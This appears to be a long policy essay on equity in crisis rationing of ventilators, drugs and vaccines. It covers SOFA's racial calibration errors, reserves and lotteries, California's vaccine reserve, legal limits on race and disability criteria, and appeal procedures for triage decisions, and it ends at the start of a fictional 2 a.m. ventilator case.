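The COVID-19 relief fund for American hospitals shows why the comparison has to allow for need. The formula used each hospital's past revenue, location, patients' insurance status and number of COVID-19 admissions, according to NBER's *Racial Disparities in COVID-19 Hospital Funding*, a summary of research by Kakani and colleagues. The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020) reports that the counties with the highest share of Black residents received $506 per resident, compared with $380 in other counties. That is a third more, but among counties with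 the same funding, the disproportionately Black ones had significantly more COVID-19 and hospitals in worse financial shape.

The likely cause is the formula's use of revenue. A hospital earns little if its patients are uninsured or its prices are low, however sick the patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues found a similar mistake in 2019 in a commercial algorithm that used patients' past medical costs to decide who needed extra care. Relief funding did partly reflect need. Cantor, Qureshi and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between COVID-19 Relief Funds and Hospital Characteristics in the US*, studied 952 hospitals and hospital groups and found that more money went to academic hospitals that were already wealthy, but also to hospitals with more COVID-19 cases.

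The measure of need must come from outside the algorithm. If a department defines need by the score itself, any allocation that follows the score will look fair. Deaths and hospital admissions are better measures, although they also miss people who never reached a hospital.

Small numbers also make inequity hard to show. In spring 2020, six hospitals in the Boston area gave intensive care patients priority scores in case they had to ration, which they never did. Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, examined 498 of these patients. The lowest priority group included 12 of the 79 Black patients (15.2%) and 34 of the 419 others (8.1%). At the others' rate, about six Black patients would have been in that group, so the difference amounts to roughly six people. The study also does not show whether the scores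 were wrong or the Black patients were sicker. A higher share of Black than white patients died in hospital (26.6% against 20.8%), but that gap could easily be due to chance.

### SOFA's accuracy for Black and white patients

A score is well calibrated if the deaths it predicts match the deaths that occur. A score can rank patients equally well within two groups but still be badly calibrated for one of them, predicting too many deaths at every score level. When the groups compete for the same ventilators, that error gives the group lower priority.

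Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, looked for this error in SOFA, the organ failure score that many American triage plans use. They analysed 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, of which 16,688 were by Black patients. The median score was 4 for both races. Black patients nonetheless died less often than white patients in the top tier of three widely imitated rationing rules:

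| Rule developed in | SOFA scores in top tier | White patients who died | Black patients who died | Black patients wrongly left out of top tier, by Miller and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0–5 | 3.8% | 2.7% | 15.6% |
| New York | 0–7 | 5.1% | 4.0% | 9.0% |
| Maryland | 0–8 | 5.7% | 4.6% | 6.5% |

To produce the last column, Miller and colleagues raised the cut-off for Black patients until those who qualified had the same adjusted odds of dying as the white patients who qualified. This required a 2-point increase. They then counted the patients who would qualify under the higher cut-off.

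Those estimates are probably too high, because they compare everyone in the tier and not just the patients near the cut-off. If patients with a score of 5 die equally often in both groups, but one group has more patients who are barely ill, that group's average mortality will be lower even though the cut-off treats borderline patients alike. Just past Pennsylvania's cut-off, the score somewhat overstated Black patients' risk relative to white patients', since 10.9% of Black patients and 12.4% of white patients with scores of 6 to 8 died. But those Black patients were far more likely to die than the average white patient in the top tier.

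Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably allocating resources during crises*, found the same kind of error in a separate sample. Among 113,158 patients with sepsis or respiratory failure at 27 hospitals, SOFA predicted too many deaths for Black patients and too few for white patients. In their simulation, 9.4% of all Black patients wrongly missed the highest priority. A more detailed score based on laboratory results ranked patients better (AUC 0.76, against 0.68 for SOFA) but made the same racial error. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* reports that SOFA and two other scores over-predicted deaths in every ethnic group, most of all for African American and Hispanic patients. Miller and colleagues also used one of its two databases, so its evidence is only partly independent of theirs.

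The results for COVID-19 are less consistent. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found that Black patients at Yale's hospitals were more likely than white patients to have a score of 6 or more. If SOFA exaggerated their risk of death, Black patients should die less often than white patients with the same score. But *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* found no such difference among 2,523 COVID-19 patients after adjusting for SOFA, age and other factors, although its estimate was imprecise.

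*Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* examined 3,707 ventilated admissions in Rochester, New York, about a third of them with COVID-19. White patients had slightly higher SOFA scores than Black patients, and the two groups' survival was similar after adjustment for age. A Rochester hospital that adopted a correction based on national data might therefore have adjusted for an error that was absent from its own patients' scores. The national studies are good reason to suspect SOFA, but each state or hospital system should check its own records before changing the rule.

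### Finding the cause

Part of SOFA's error comes from creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure to assess kidney function. Black patients have higher levels on average than white patients with the same kidney function, so they may receive points for organ failure they do not have. Miller and colleagues found that Black patients died less often than white patients with the same kidney points, but more often than white patients with the same points for platelets, the blood cells that help clotting. They found no clear difference for the other four organ systems. When Ashana and colleagues removed creatinine from the score, the racial error shrank. Colorado modified its SOFA score in 2021 to reduce the bias attributed to creatinine.

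Age is another likely cause. The Black patients in Miller and colleagues' sample were nearly eight years younger on average than the white patients, and SOFA does not count age. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, a 2025 study, added it. These were the results in the group of patients that the researchers kept aside to test the new score:

| Group | Actual deaths | Predicted by SOFA | Predicted by SOFA plus age |
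|---|---|---|---|
| White | 14.5% | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Black | 12.0% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Hispanic | 8.9% | 13.2% | 11.9% |
| Other | 15.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Adding age nearly removed the error for white patients, barely changed it for Black patients and made it worse for the "other" group. Miller and colleagues also found that a racial gap remained after they adjusted for age, chronic illness and diagnosis. They suggest that long-term hardship may change how the body responds to illness, but they could not test this with their data.

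Using age can also change an allocation substantially. In the Rochester simulation, with one ventilator for every two patients, ranking people by age saved about 29 more lives per thousand patients than a lottery, while New York's SOFA rule saved about 13 more than the lottery. But the age rule gave ventilators to 60% of Black patients, 65% of Hispanic patients and 47% of white patients, because the white patients were older. Across the rules in that study, the ones that saved more lives also produced wider gaps between racial groups, so an official who wants equal shares would choose a different rule from one who wants the most survivors.

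### Choosing a remedy

Removing a faulty variable is the most direct remedy when researchers have traced the error to it. The new score applies to everyone, and nobody has to record a patient's race. But removing a variable also discards information, so a score without creatinine will miss some patients whose kidneys really are failing.

Adding points for a disadvantaged group moves its members up the list without changing the rest of the score. Officials cannot easily predict the size of the effect, because it depends on how many people are near the cut-off that week, so two points might move ten patients or a hundred.

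A reserve instead sets aside a number of courses for the group, and the score ranks people within the group. *Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing* (Aziz and Brandl, 2021) distinguishes two designs that officials could easily confuse. Under a minimum guarantee, courses that the group wins from the open pool count towards its reserve. Under an "over-and-above" reserve, the group gets its reserved courses in addition to any it wins from the open pool.

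A weighted lottery gives everyone a chance but gives some people better odds. In 2020, hospitals in the UPMC system in Pennsylvania used one to allocate remdesivir, a COVID-19 drug, and improved the odds for patients from deprived neighbourhoods. A lottery avoids relying on a disputed score, but it loses any accurate information the score provides.

These remedies would have different effects in the example of 400 courses. The over-and-above row assumes that B wins 15% of the open courses, as it did before:

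| Rule | Courses for A | Courses for B |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 340 (23%) | 60 (12%) |
| 25% reserve for B, minimum guarantee | 300 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
| 25% reserve for B, over and above | 255 (17%) | 145 (29%) |
| Equal lottery | 300 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
| Lottery with chances 25% higher for B | 282 (19%) | 118 (24%) |

An order that said only "25% of courses are reserved for group B" could therefore mean 100 courses or 145. To equalise the rates with an over-and-above reserve, the department would need to set aside about 47 courses, or 12%.

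Overlapping reserves can also waste supplies. Suppose one course of treatment is reserved for people over 65 and another for residents of a deprived district. A district resident over 65 qualifies for both, while a person over 65 from elsewhere qualifies only for the first. If the resident takes the course for over-65s and nobody else qualifies for the district's course, the district's course goes unused and the other person goes without. Aziz and Brandl designed a procedure that allocates as many courses as possible, respects each reserve's ranking and gives nobody a reason to hide that they qualify for a category.

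Officials can use a disadvantage index to decide who receives the points, the reserve or the better odds. The index scores neighbourhoods, so they need only an address, but it misses poor people in wealthy areas and includes wealthy people in poor ones. It is an especially weak remedy for SOFA's error, because it could miss a Black patient from a prosperous suburb whose creatinine result is misleading and help a white patient from a deprived district whose result is accurate.

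### What the reserve would cost

With a minimum guarantee, the 25% reserve moves 40 courses from A to B. How much is lost depends on the patients near the cut-off, because they are the ones who gain or lose a course.

Suppose each course taken from A would have saved 0.03 lives on average. Based on the score, each course given to the next patients in B would save only 0.025 lives, so moving 40 courses would lose a net 40 × (0.03 − 0.025) = 0.2 lives. But if the score underestimates the benefit to B and the true figure is 0.04, the move would save a net 40 × (0.04 − 0.03) = 0.4 lives.

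An official who uses the disputed score to estimate how many lives correcting it would save or lose has assumed that the score is right. She should use B's actual outcomes where she has them. If she thinks either 0.025 or 0.04 could be right, the reserve neither saves nor loses lives on average when the chance of 0.04 is one in three. If the two are equally likely, it would save an average of 0.1 lives.

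If 0.025 is correct, the reserve leads to one additional death for every 2,000 courses the department distributes. People would disagree about whether equal access justifies that. Outcomes near the cut-off also change as the reserve grows, because each additional course comes from a patient in A who would benefit more than the previous one and goes to a patient in B who would benefit less than the previous one. The figures for the first 40 courses therefore do not justify moving another 40.

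### Balancing equity against total infections

Equity does not always reduce the total benefit. In their simulation of Johnson County, with about 146,000 people, Keithley and colleagues used an algorithm that chose vaccine allocations with the highest value of

*benefit = share of infections averted − α × disparity*

Disparity is the infection rate in a protected group divided by the rate among everyone else, and any ratio below 1 is counted as 1. The weight α (alpha) represents how much officials care about disparity. Suppose one allocation averts 40% of infections with a disparity of 1.4, and another averts 38% with a disparity of 1. The first is better if α is 0, but the second is better if α is 0.5, because the first then has a value of 0.40 − 0.5 × 1.4 = −0.30 and the second has a value of 0.38 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.12.

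The algorithm simulates sending one shipment to each neighbourhood in turn, keeps the best choice and repeats until the vaccine runs out. In one experiment, the protected group was people in highly deprived areas. With enough vaccine for 5% of the county, every version that counted disparity brought it down to 1, while the version that ignored it left it at 1.4. Without counting disparity, closing the gap required vaccinating about 15% of the county. Counting disparity raised total infections by at most 3%. When the protected group was essential workers, the version with the highest α had the smallest disparity and the fewest infections.

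Prioritising the protected groups sacrificed little overall health benefit because they were also more likely to catch the disease or fall seriously ill, so protecting them prevented a lot of illness. When Keithley and colleagues planned the allocation with a model that left out this extra risk, the protected group's infection rate reached about three times everyone else's, even though the formula accounted for disparity. They also assumed that everyone offered a vaccine takes it and that it works perfectly. In a real campaign, doses sent to a deprived area may sit unused if the clinics there cannot give them fast enough.

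### California's 40% reserve

California tried a large reserve in March 2021. Before it began, the state ranked 44th of 48 for vaccinating people in its most vulnerable counties, according to a federal report covered by Good Morning America. The Governor's Office explained the change in *California Leads with Public Health and Vaccine Equity* (2021). The most disadvantaged quarter of the state had suffered 40% of COVID-19 cases and deaths, and the wealthiest Californians were getting vaccinated at nearly twice the rate of the most vulnerable.

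The state identified that quarter with the Healthy Places Index, which combines 25 neighbourhood characteristics, such as income, housing and air quality, and weights them by how well they predict life expectancy. From March 2, ZIP codes in the lowest quarter of the index received 40% of the vaccine supply and each of the other quarters received 20%. *The integration of health equity into policy to reduce disparities* (Kwan, Vargo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 27% of the population lived in the lowest quarter, so its residents were allocated about 1.8 times as many doses per person as other Californians.

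The index does not include race. Kwan and colleagues, some of whom work for the state health department, count this as an advantage in California because Proposition 209, a 1996 ballot measure, limits the state's use of race in policy. Leaving race out also made the index more practical, because at any given time officials lacked race data for between half and three-quarters of COVID-19 cases but could classify nearly all cases by address.

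California also gave wealthier areas a reason to support the reserve. The state would relax its limits on businesses and gatherings everywhere once the lowest quarter had received two million doses, and again at four million. Kwan and colleagues report that the lowest quarter passed both targets in March.

Vaccination in the prioritised areas rose by 28.4% after the policy began, according to TechTarget's report on a later evaluation. The reserve prevented an estimated 160,892 cases, 10,248 hospital admissions and 679 deaths there over eight months, according to the evaluation. These figures cover only the areas that gained doses. They do not subtract any illness caused by longer waits elsewhere, so they do not establish the net benefit for the state.

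The gap narrowed slowly. By the end of June 2021, clinics had given 85 doses per 100 residents in the lowest quarter and 134 in the highest. These totals include doses given before the reserve began. The lowest quarter first had the highest monthly rate in June. The reserve controlled where doses went, but people still had to get an appointment, and someone from a wealthier area could drive in for one. The state also reserved appointments for hard-hit communities and gave their clinics more money, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the 40% share.

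### Disability and age

Some remedies and criteria are unlawful even though they seem sensible. In March 2020, disability groups complained to the US Department of Health and Human Services about several states' triage plans. An old Alabama plan described people with severe intellectual disabilities as poor candidates for ventilators. On March 28, the department's civil rights office responded with a bulletin warning that discrimination law still applied in an emergency, and that hospitals could not refuse care because of stereotypes or judgements about a disabled person's quality of life or worth.

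Alabama withdrew its plan in April. Tennessee agreed in June to remove blanket exclusions and to let clinicians adjust a patient's score if a long-standing disability had raised it. SOFA, for example, uses a coma scale that tests speech, so a patient who has never been able to speak can look sicker than she is.

England had a similar dispute. On March 20, 2020, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance, told hospitals to consider every adult's frailty when deciding on intensive care, using a scale from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill). The score depends heavily on how much help a person needs with daily life, so a healthy 30-year-old with a learning disability could count as frail. Charities and families objected, and some threatened legal action. On March 25, NICE kept the scale for older patients but told doctors not to use it for younger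 people or for anyone with a stable long-term disability, a learning disability or autism, and to assess them individually instead.

Disability advocates also object to rules that count long-term life expectancy or chronic illness, because poverty and poor care cause some of that illness. Miller and colleagues' data give this objection some support. Under the Pennsylvania rule, chronic illness lowered the priority of 9.6% of Black patients and 6.8% of white patients. Defenders of these rules reply that a ventilator used for someone who will soon die could have given someone else decades of life. The American settlements mostly took a middle position, in which doctors may consider an individual's chance of surviving the present illness but may not exclude people by diagnosis.

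Massachusetts published its triage rules on April 7, 2020, and revised them on April 20 after advocates for minority and disabled patients complained. The compromise replaced the list of chronic illnesses with a doctor's estimate of whether the patient would live for one year and for five. This removed the automatic penalty for a diagnosis but made the result depend on forecasts for individual patients, which doctors often get wrong.

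### Race as a criterion

In December 2021, when new COVID-19 drugs were scarce, New York told doctors to treat "non-white race or Hispanic/Latino ethnicity" as a risk factor when deciding who should get them. Minnesota and Utah used scores that added points for it. Supporters argued that these groups were more likely to die of COVID-19, partly because of past discrimination, and that ignoring this would lead to more deaths. Opponents argued that states were denying people medicine because of their race, and that doctors could ask about diabetes, housing or work instead of using race to guess at them.

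Minnesota and Utah dropped the points for race in January 2022 under threat of lawsuits. Two New York City residents sued over their state's guidance, but the courts dismissed the case because they had not shown that the guidance harmed them. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023, so the courts never decided whether the guidance was constitutional. American governments that classify people by race must show that doing so serves a compelling goal that they could not achieve by less drastic means. The Supreme Court applied this test strictly when it ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023, and a rule that used race to allocate drugs would probably fail it.

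Miller and colleagues' higher cut-off for Black patients would face the same objection, even though it aims to correct a measurement error. Removing creatinine from the score would avoid it, because the new score would treat every patient alike. Reserves based on neighbourhood are also legally safer, but they can still be challenged. Critics say that choosing an index for its racial effects is still racial discrimination. A federal appeals court rejected a similar argument about admissions at a Virginia high school in 2023, and the Supreme Court left that ruling in place. The federal Social Vulnerability Index includes minority status, so a state that uses it takes more legal risk than California did with an index that excludes race.

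Patients harmed by a neutral rule have limited legal protection. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against "disparate impact", the disadvantage a policy causes a group without naming it. SOFA's racial error has this effect, so the federal government is less likely to make a state fix it, although the order does not prevent the state from doing so.

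### Executive Order 14319

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, is narrower than its title suggests. Under the order, any large language model (a system that generates text, such as a chatbot) that a federal agency buys must be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, as opposed to favouring "diversity, equity, and inclusion". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

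The order does not cover SOFA, a vaccine formula or a statistical triage model, because none of them is a language model. It also does not bind states or private hospitals that buy their own software. It would be relevant if a federal hospital system bought a language model that read patients' notes and recommended priorities.

Supporters say that a hidden adjustment for equity would make such a tool less accurate without its users knowing why. Critics say that "ideological" is so vague that a vendor might stop testing for racial bias to protect its contracts. Vendors have a partial answer in the order itself, since a score that predicts too many deaths for Black patients is inaccurate and correcting it is consistent with truth-seeking. A reserve is a choice about values, so an agency would be safer stating it in a published rule than asking the vendor to build it into the model.

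### Testing, publishing and reviewing the change

Before adopting the reserve, the department should run the old and new rules on the same past patients. *Simulating crisis triage* describes a thorough way to do this for ventilators. The researchers used records of 2,365 patients from New York City's first COVID-19 surge and simulated each of eight rationing strategies 10,000 times. Under most of the strategies, the simulated hospital decided every morning who would get or keep a ventilator.

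Two of the simulation's assumptions matter for any such test. It treats a missing laboratory result as normal, which makes a patient look healthier. If one group gets fewer blood tests, that alone could change its priority. The simulation also assumes that every patient refused a ventilator dies, because the records don't show who would have survived without one. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with some of these patients surviving. A department testing how a drug is allocated would have to be more careful with this assumption, since most people who go without antivirals recover anyway.

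In the model state health department, the data officer calculates the rates for each group and runs the test before the allocation committee gives its advice. For the 25% reserve, the published notice would include:

- the rates of 22.7% and 12%, and the evidence that the two groups' needs are equal
- the suspected cause, and why the department chose a reserve over changing the score
- the wording of the rule, including that it is a minimum guarantee
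- the estimated effect on lives, from a loss of 0.2 to a gain of 0.4
- the 40 courses that group A will lose
- what happens to reserved courses that nobody claims

Unclaimed courses could return to the open pool after two days so that the drug does not expire unused. The Massachusetts revision came 13 days after the first version, and hospitals in the Boston study began using it eight days later. A department that prepares its data and draft rules before an emergency could probably move faster.

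At its first review, after 30 days, the panel should know whether B's rate has reached 20% and whether patients used the reserved courses. It may not yet know how many lives the change saved. At the expected rates, 40 courses would save one or two people, too few to distinguish a true benefit of 0.04 from one of 0.025. The panel would need to combine results from many weeks or several states. Until then, it should judge the reserve mainly on access and on whether the evidence of an error in the score still holds.

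## Deciding a request to override a single recommendation

A doctor may disagree when the triage officer ranks a patient second for the only free ventilator. A reserve or a new cut-off would only affect later allocations, so the doctor has to ask the hospital to override this recommendation. The hospital must decide before the ventilator goes to someone else. If it grants the request, another patient usually loses the ventilator, often without knowing about the discussion.

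Most procedures for such requests are untested plans. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law set one out in its *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015). *No protocol and no liability* reports that when COVID-19 arrived, Governor Cuomo answered a question about triage policy with "there's no protocol", and a health department spokesperson said "we have no guidelines". Han and Koch, who worked on the guidelines, wrote in July 2020 in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* that no state or hospital had officially needed to ration ventilators by SOFA score. The arguments behind these plans are therefore more useful than any results for judging them. The best record of real appeals comes from a routine service, the British panel that considers exceptions for liver transplants.

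### Who may ask, and on what grounds

New York's guidelines would let doctors, patients and relatives ask for a review. The University of California Critical Care Bioethics Working Group's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Resources under Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) allows only clinicians to file an appeal, though the treating doctor should take the family's concerns into account. A clinician can tell a scoring mistake from a disappointing result and point a colleague to the right blood test. But under that rule the patient depends on a doctor who may be busy, or reluctant to challenge a senior colleague. The New York task force worried instead that doctors' duty to their own patients would lead them to contest refusals even when a ventilator would not help.

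*Developing a Thai national critical care allocation guideline during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Marshall, Archer and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft guideline with a two-stage appeal. A patient, relative or legal representative could object to the hospital immediately, and a review committee could then settle the dispute by majority vote. The drafters consulted 21 people, including doctors, lawyers, religious leaders and civil society groups. Civil society and social science participants wanted the appeal because it gave patients a voice. The doctors and lawyers opposed it because it would put more pressure on treating doctors, who must make the decision themselves under Thai law. Participants also feared delays and thought that a person's ability to appeal would depend on social class.

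They agreed to drop the appeal. Doctors would instead talk regularly with families, and hospitals would keep a registry of decisions for uninvolved staff or outside experts to check. New cases then fell below three a day, and officials put formal endorsement of the guideline on hold.

The objection about class is a good one, but there are other ways to meet it. Under the University of California plan, a committee automatically reviews every decision about a patient who cannot make decisions and has nobody to speak for them. A hospital could go further and recheck every refused patient who missed a cut-off by a point or two, whether or not anyone complained.

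The grounds allowed for an appeal matter as much as the right to appeal. In California, a live appeal may claim only that the triage team got the score wrong. The *Health Care Crisis Protocol for the State of Nebraska* (Nebraska Medical Emergency Operations Center, 2021) also accepts claims that the officer misapplied a tiebreaker. New York would hear complaints of procedural or technical injustice, for example that an officer decided to take a patient off a ventilator without considering all the relevant criteria. Fiest, Krewulak and colleagues (2020) reviewed 83 articles in *Allocation of intensive care resources during an infectious disease outbreak* and found that some proposals also allow appeals based on new clinical information. Hospitals should probably accept this ground too, because a patient who has improved since the last blood test has an outdated score, and a colleague can quickly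 confirm the improvement.

Neither the California plan nor the Nebraska plan allows appeals against the allocation framework itself. This seems right for a decision made at night, since an objection to the framework should go to the people who can change it for everyone.

### Checking the data

Whoever receives the request should first recalculate the score from the original records. If this turns up a mistake, nobody has to decide whether the patient deserves an exception.

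The records may be incomplete. *Simulating crisis triage* reports that 522 of 24,138 patient-days of ventilator use had to be filled in because staff had not documented them, and that records of when patients came off ventilators were inconsistent. A reviewer should therefore confirm that the ventilator in question is free. Blood results may also be missing. Nebraska tells the triage officer to make the best estimate possible, but the paper reports that in practice staff count missing results as normal, so an appeal could uncover a result that lowers the patient's own priority.

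The reviewer can check only the disputed score or also the score of the patient who stands to lose. Checking both takes a few more minutes, but a mistake in either one can change who should get the ventilator. New York forbids triage officers to compare patients with each other because comparisons can introduce bias. A reviewer can follow that rule by working out each score separately and using the published cut-offs to set the order.

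### A different decision-maker and a deadline

Someone who has misread a chart may misread it again. Ontario's pandemic plan, which the New York task force cites, recommended that appeals go to people who took no part in the original decision, and to several if possible. Nebraska does not require this when a first decision is appealed, and the triage team recalculates its own score. This is quick and will catch an arithmetic error, but it may not catch a misunderstanding of the rule. In California, a separate review committee recalculates the score, ideally within 30 minutes. The committee may include triage officers, so it would need to exclude the one whose score is in dispute.

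Both states' plans are stricter about taking a ventilator away from a patient who is using it. California's committee reviews every such case automatically. In Nebraska, the patient, a surrogate or a clinician may appeal on any ground except disagreement with the framework. Three committee members make a quorum and can confer remotely, and a simple majority vote is final. The right to appeal does not cover patients whom staff put on a ventilator in an emergency, before a triage officer could assess them.

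In *Operationalization of critical care triage during a pandemic surge using protocolized communication*, Anantham, Chai-Lim and colleagues (2020) propose a slower procedure in which a review committee gives a binding answer within about a day. A patient who cannot wait that long receives intensive care in the meantime, on the explicit understanding that staff may withdraw it if the appeal fails.

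Temporary support is humane while the hospital has a spare ventilator. If only one is left, giving it to the patient who appealed effectively decides the appeal, because the other patient who needs it may die before the committee answers. If the appeal fails, staff must also take the ventilator from someone who is using it, which is harder for everyone than refusing it at the start. A one-day deadline works better for patients who are still stable, as were many of those the committee in Alcorcón considered.

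| Plan | Who may appeal | Grounds | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York State Task Force on Life and the Law | Doctors, patients, relatives | Procedural or technical error | Not specified | Before staff carry out the decision |
| University of California Critical Care Bioethics Working Group | Clinicians | Wrong score | Review committee | Ideally 30 minutes |
| Nebraska Medical Emergency Operations Center, first decisions | Clinicians, patients, relatives | Wrong score or tiebreaker | The triage team | Prompt, no fixed limit |
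| Nebraska Medical Emergency Operations Center, withdrawals | Clinicians, patients, surrogates | Anything except the framework itself | Committee majority | Before the delay harms patients in the queue |
| Anantham and colleagues | Doctors who disagree, patients, relatives | Criteria wrongly applied | Review committee | About a day |
| Thai draft in Marshall and colleagues, later dropped | Patients, relatives, legal representatives | Any disputed decision | The hospital, then a committee majority | Immediate first stage |

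### Reasons, notice and later review

Under the University of California plan, staff should give patients or their surrogates a plain written explanation of the triage and appeals process, and explain aloud the medical facts behind the decision, with an interpreter if necessary. In Nebraska, the committee should record enough detail to show that it considered the matter properly. Giving full reasons helps families and later reviewers but takes staff away from patients. Indiana's 2014 plan, which the New York task force quotes, gives saving lives priority over record-keeping if there are too few people for both.

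During the night, a short reason is enough if it identifies the fact, the rule and the source, and the fuller explanation can wait until morning. An officer can write "potassium result belonged to another patient" in seconds. If the reason takes a page, the officer is probably making a judgement that calls for a second opinion.

The California and Nebraska rules cover what to tell the patient whose treatment is under review, but not what to tell a patient who loses a place in line because someone else's appeal succeeded. Telling that patient beforehand gives them a chance to point out a mistake, but it takes time and may prompt a second appeal. Telling them afterwards is faster but gives them no say. A workable compromise is to call the patient's doctor before moving the ventilator, allow a few minutes for a reply, and then inform the family. Neither conversation needs to reveal who the other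 patient is.

Reviewing decisions later is too slow to save the patient, but it can find errors that nobody appealed. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law recommended combining it with narrow live appeals, partly because it thought courts were more likely to accept the combination as due process. Hospitals could allow fuller appeals if patients with the disease usually had some time before they needed a ventilator, but they might manage only the later review if staff were completely overwhelmed.

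### The UK National Appeals Panel

Britain's National Appeals Panel considers patients who need a liver transplant but do not meet the national criteria for joining the waiting list. *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation* (Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines every appeal from the panel's first ten years, 2011 to 2020.

Only the country's seven liver transplant centres can appeal, using a standard form. The chair, who has no vote, first checks that the case is eligible. The six centres that did not submit the appeal then have one vote each. To list a patient, the panel generally requires a more than 50% chance of surviving five years with an acceptable quality of life. The patient must also face a risk of more than 9% of dying from liver disease within a year without a transplant, or have a poor quality of life that treatment cannot otherwise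 improve.

In ordinary cases, the panel answers within five working days, and four centres have to vote yes. If the centres reach no consensus within seven days, the chair may decide. "Super-urgent" patients could die within hours or days, so centres have 12 hours to respond. An urgent appeal passes if four centres vote yes or if no more than two object. Under that wording, a centre's failure to reply helps an urgent patient but makes four yes votes harder to reach in an ordinary case.

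| Appeals | Submitted | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, super-urgent | 56 | 52 (93%) |
| Adults, ordinary | 83 | 66 (80%) |
| Children | 10 | 10 (100%) |
| Total | 149 | 128 (86%) |

The panel declined 19 appeals, most of them for patients whose cancer was likely to return or had already spread. Centres withdrew the other two. A centre could resubmit a declined case only with new information.

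Approval gave patients a place on the list but no special priority. Of the 118 approved adults, 95 received a transplant. Ten of the others became too ill and came off the list, and two died waiting. Of those who had transplants, 98% were alive after one year and 90% after five, compared with about 95% and 83% nationally for adults having a planned first transplant for a standard reason.

These are good results for a group in which one in five was on a ventilator at the time of surgery, but they do not show that exceptional patients do better than standard ones. Half of the transplanted adults were under 40, and Hakeem and colleagues had no matched comparison group. They also measured survival from the day of the transplant, which leaves out patients who died waiting. More importantly for allocation, they did not follow the people who would otherwise have received those 95 livers, so we cannot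 tell from this study whether the appeals increased the total number of lives saved.

### What hospitals can learn from a non-emergency panel

Several of the panel's rules would work in an emergency. The side making the request does not vote. The deadline depends on how long the patient can wait, and everyone knows in advance what happens if a member doesn't answer a call. Hakeem and colleagues also suggest adding conditions that the panel repeatedly approves, such as acute intermittent porphyria, to the ordinary criteria, much as repeated exceptions in the model state plan lead to a rule change.

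The voting centres have their own patients waiting for livers from the same national supply, so each approval slightly reduces those patients' chances. This is a conflict of interest, but it also gives voters a reason to consider the patients who would lose out. A hospital committee could get some of the same benefit by asking one member to speak for the patients still in the queue.

The panel's speed and workload are much less relevant, since it received about 15 appeals a year from the whole country and even its 12-hour limit is far too long for a patient who needs a ventilator now. Its task also differs, because it decides whether a patient deserves an exception to correctly applied criteria, while reviewers under most crisis plans check only whether staff made a mistake. A hospital should not aim for the panel's 86% approval rate either, because transplant centres select strong cases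 and the chair screens them. If 86% of appeals against ventilator scores succeeded, the hospital would have good reason to stop using the scores.

### How much to allow while patients wait

The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law accepted that live appeals, which are heard before a decision takes effect, give patients the greatest protection against an unjust refusal. They can also reveal abuse while there is still time to stop it. This argument for broad live appeals is strong because death is irreversible. The argument against them is that they take staff and time, and that families who argue well may win at the expense of patients whose families are absent.

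Some people oppose real-time appeals. Fiest and colleagues found several articles describing them as unfeasible in a crisis, and New York's public focus groups reached the same conclusion. The task force added that an appeal would be unlikely to change a decision that complied with clinical criteria. That is a good reason to exclude complaints about compliant decisions, but not complaints that the officer broke the rules.

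The number of appeals may also be more manageable than critics fear. The Alcorcón committee declined to approve about six patients a day. If all of them had appealed and each review had taken 30 minutes, the reviews would have taken about three hours a day. At the same rate, a hospital that refused 30 patients a day would need 15 hours.

Narrow grounds for appeal and fast answers matter because appeals can delay treatment. Suppose 100 patients appeal, each appeal holds up one ventilator for 30 minutes, and ten appeals reveal that the ventilator would have gone to the wrong patient. If each correction raises the chance that the ventilator saves a life by 20 percentage points, the appeals save two lives on average. If each delay lowers the eventual user's chance of survival by one percentage point, the 100 delays cause one additional death on average, leaving a net gain of one life.

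If the reviews took two hours and lowered survival by four percentage points, the delays would cause four deaths, and the hospital would do better without appeals. If broader grounds attracted 300 appeals but uncovered only the same ten mistakes, 30-minute reviews would prevent two deaths and cause three. These numbers are invented, and no hospital has measured the real ones, but the example suggests that an appeal system can do harm even if reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

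The fastest option is to let one person override the ranking immediately and have others review the decision afterwards. At night there may be no committee to call, and waiting for one can decide the case by default. But one tired or biased person could move a ventilator, and the review would come too late for the patient who lost it. To reduce this risk, that person should act alone only on facts a colleague can check, since people are much better at catching wrong inputs than at outguessing a working algorithm. They should also redirect only ventilators that nobody is using. Removing one from a patient should always require a committee, as it does in California.

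Narrow live appeals with these powers seem best for most hospitals, and they fit the model state plan's rule for correcting wrong inputs.

### A disputed ranking at 02:00

In the following fictional case, the hospital uses New York's SOFA tiers (up to 7, then 8 to 11) and its lottery for ties. It has also adopted a Nebraska rule that gives patients with known chronic kidney disease no more than 2 points for high creatinine, because their creatinine may be high even when they are not acutely ill.

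At 01:50 a ventilator becomes free, and staff need until 02:30 to clean and test it. Two patients are waiting. The triage officer on duty has given Mrs Hall a score of 9 and Mr Webb a score of 8. Both scores fall in the second tier, and Mr Webb wins the lottery.

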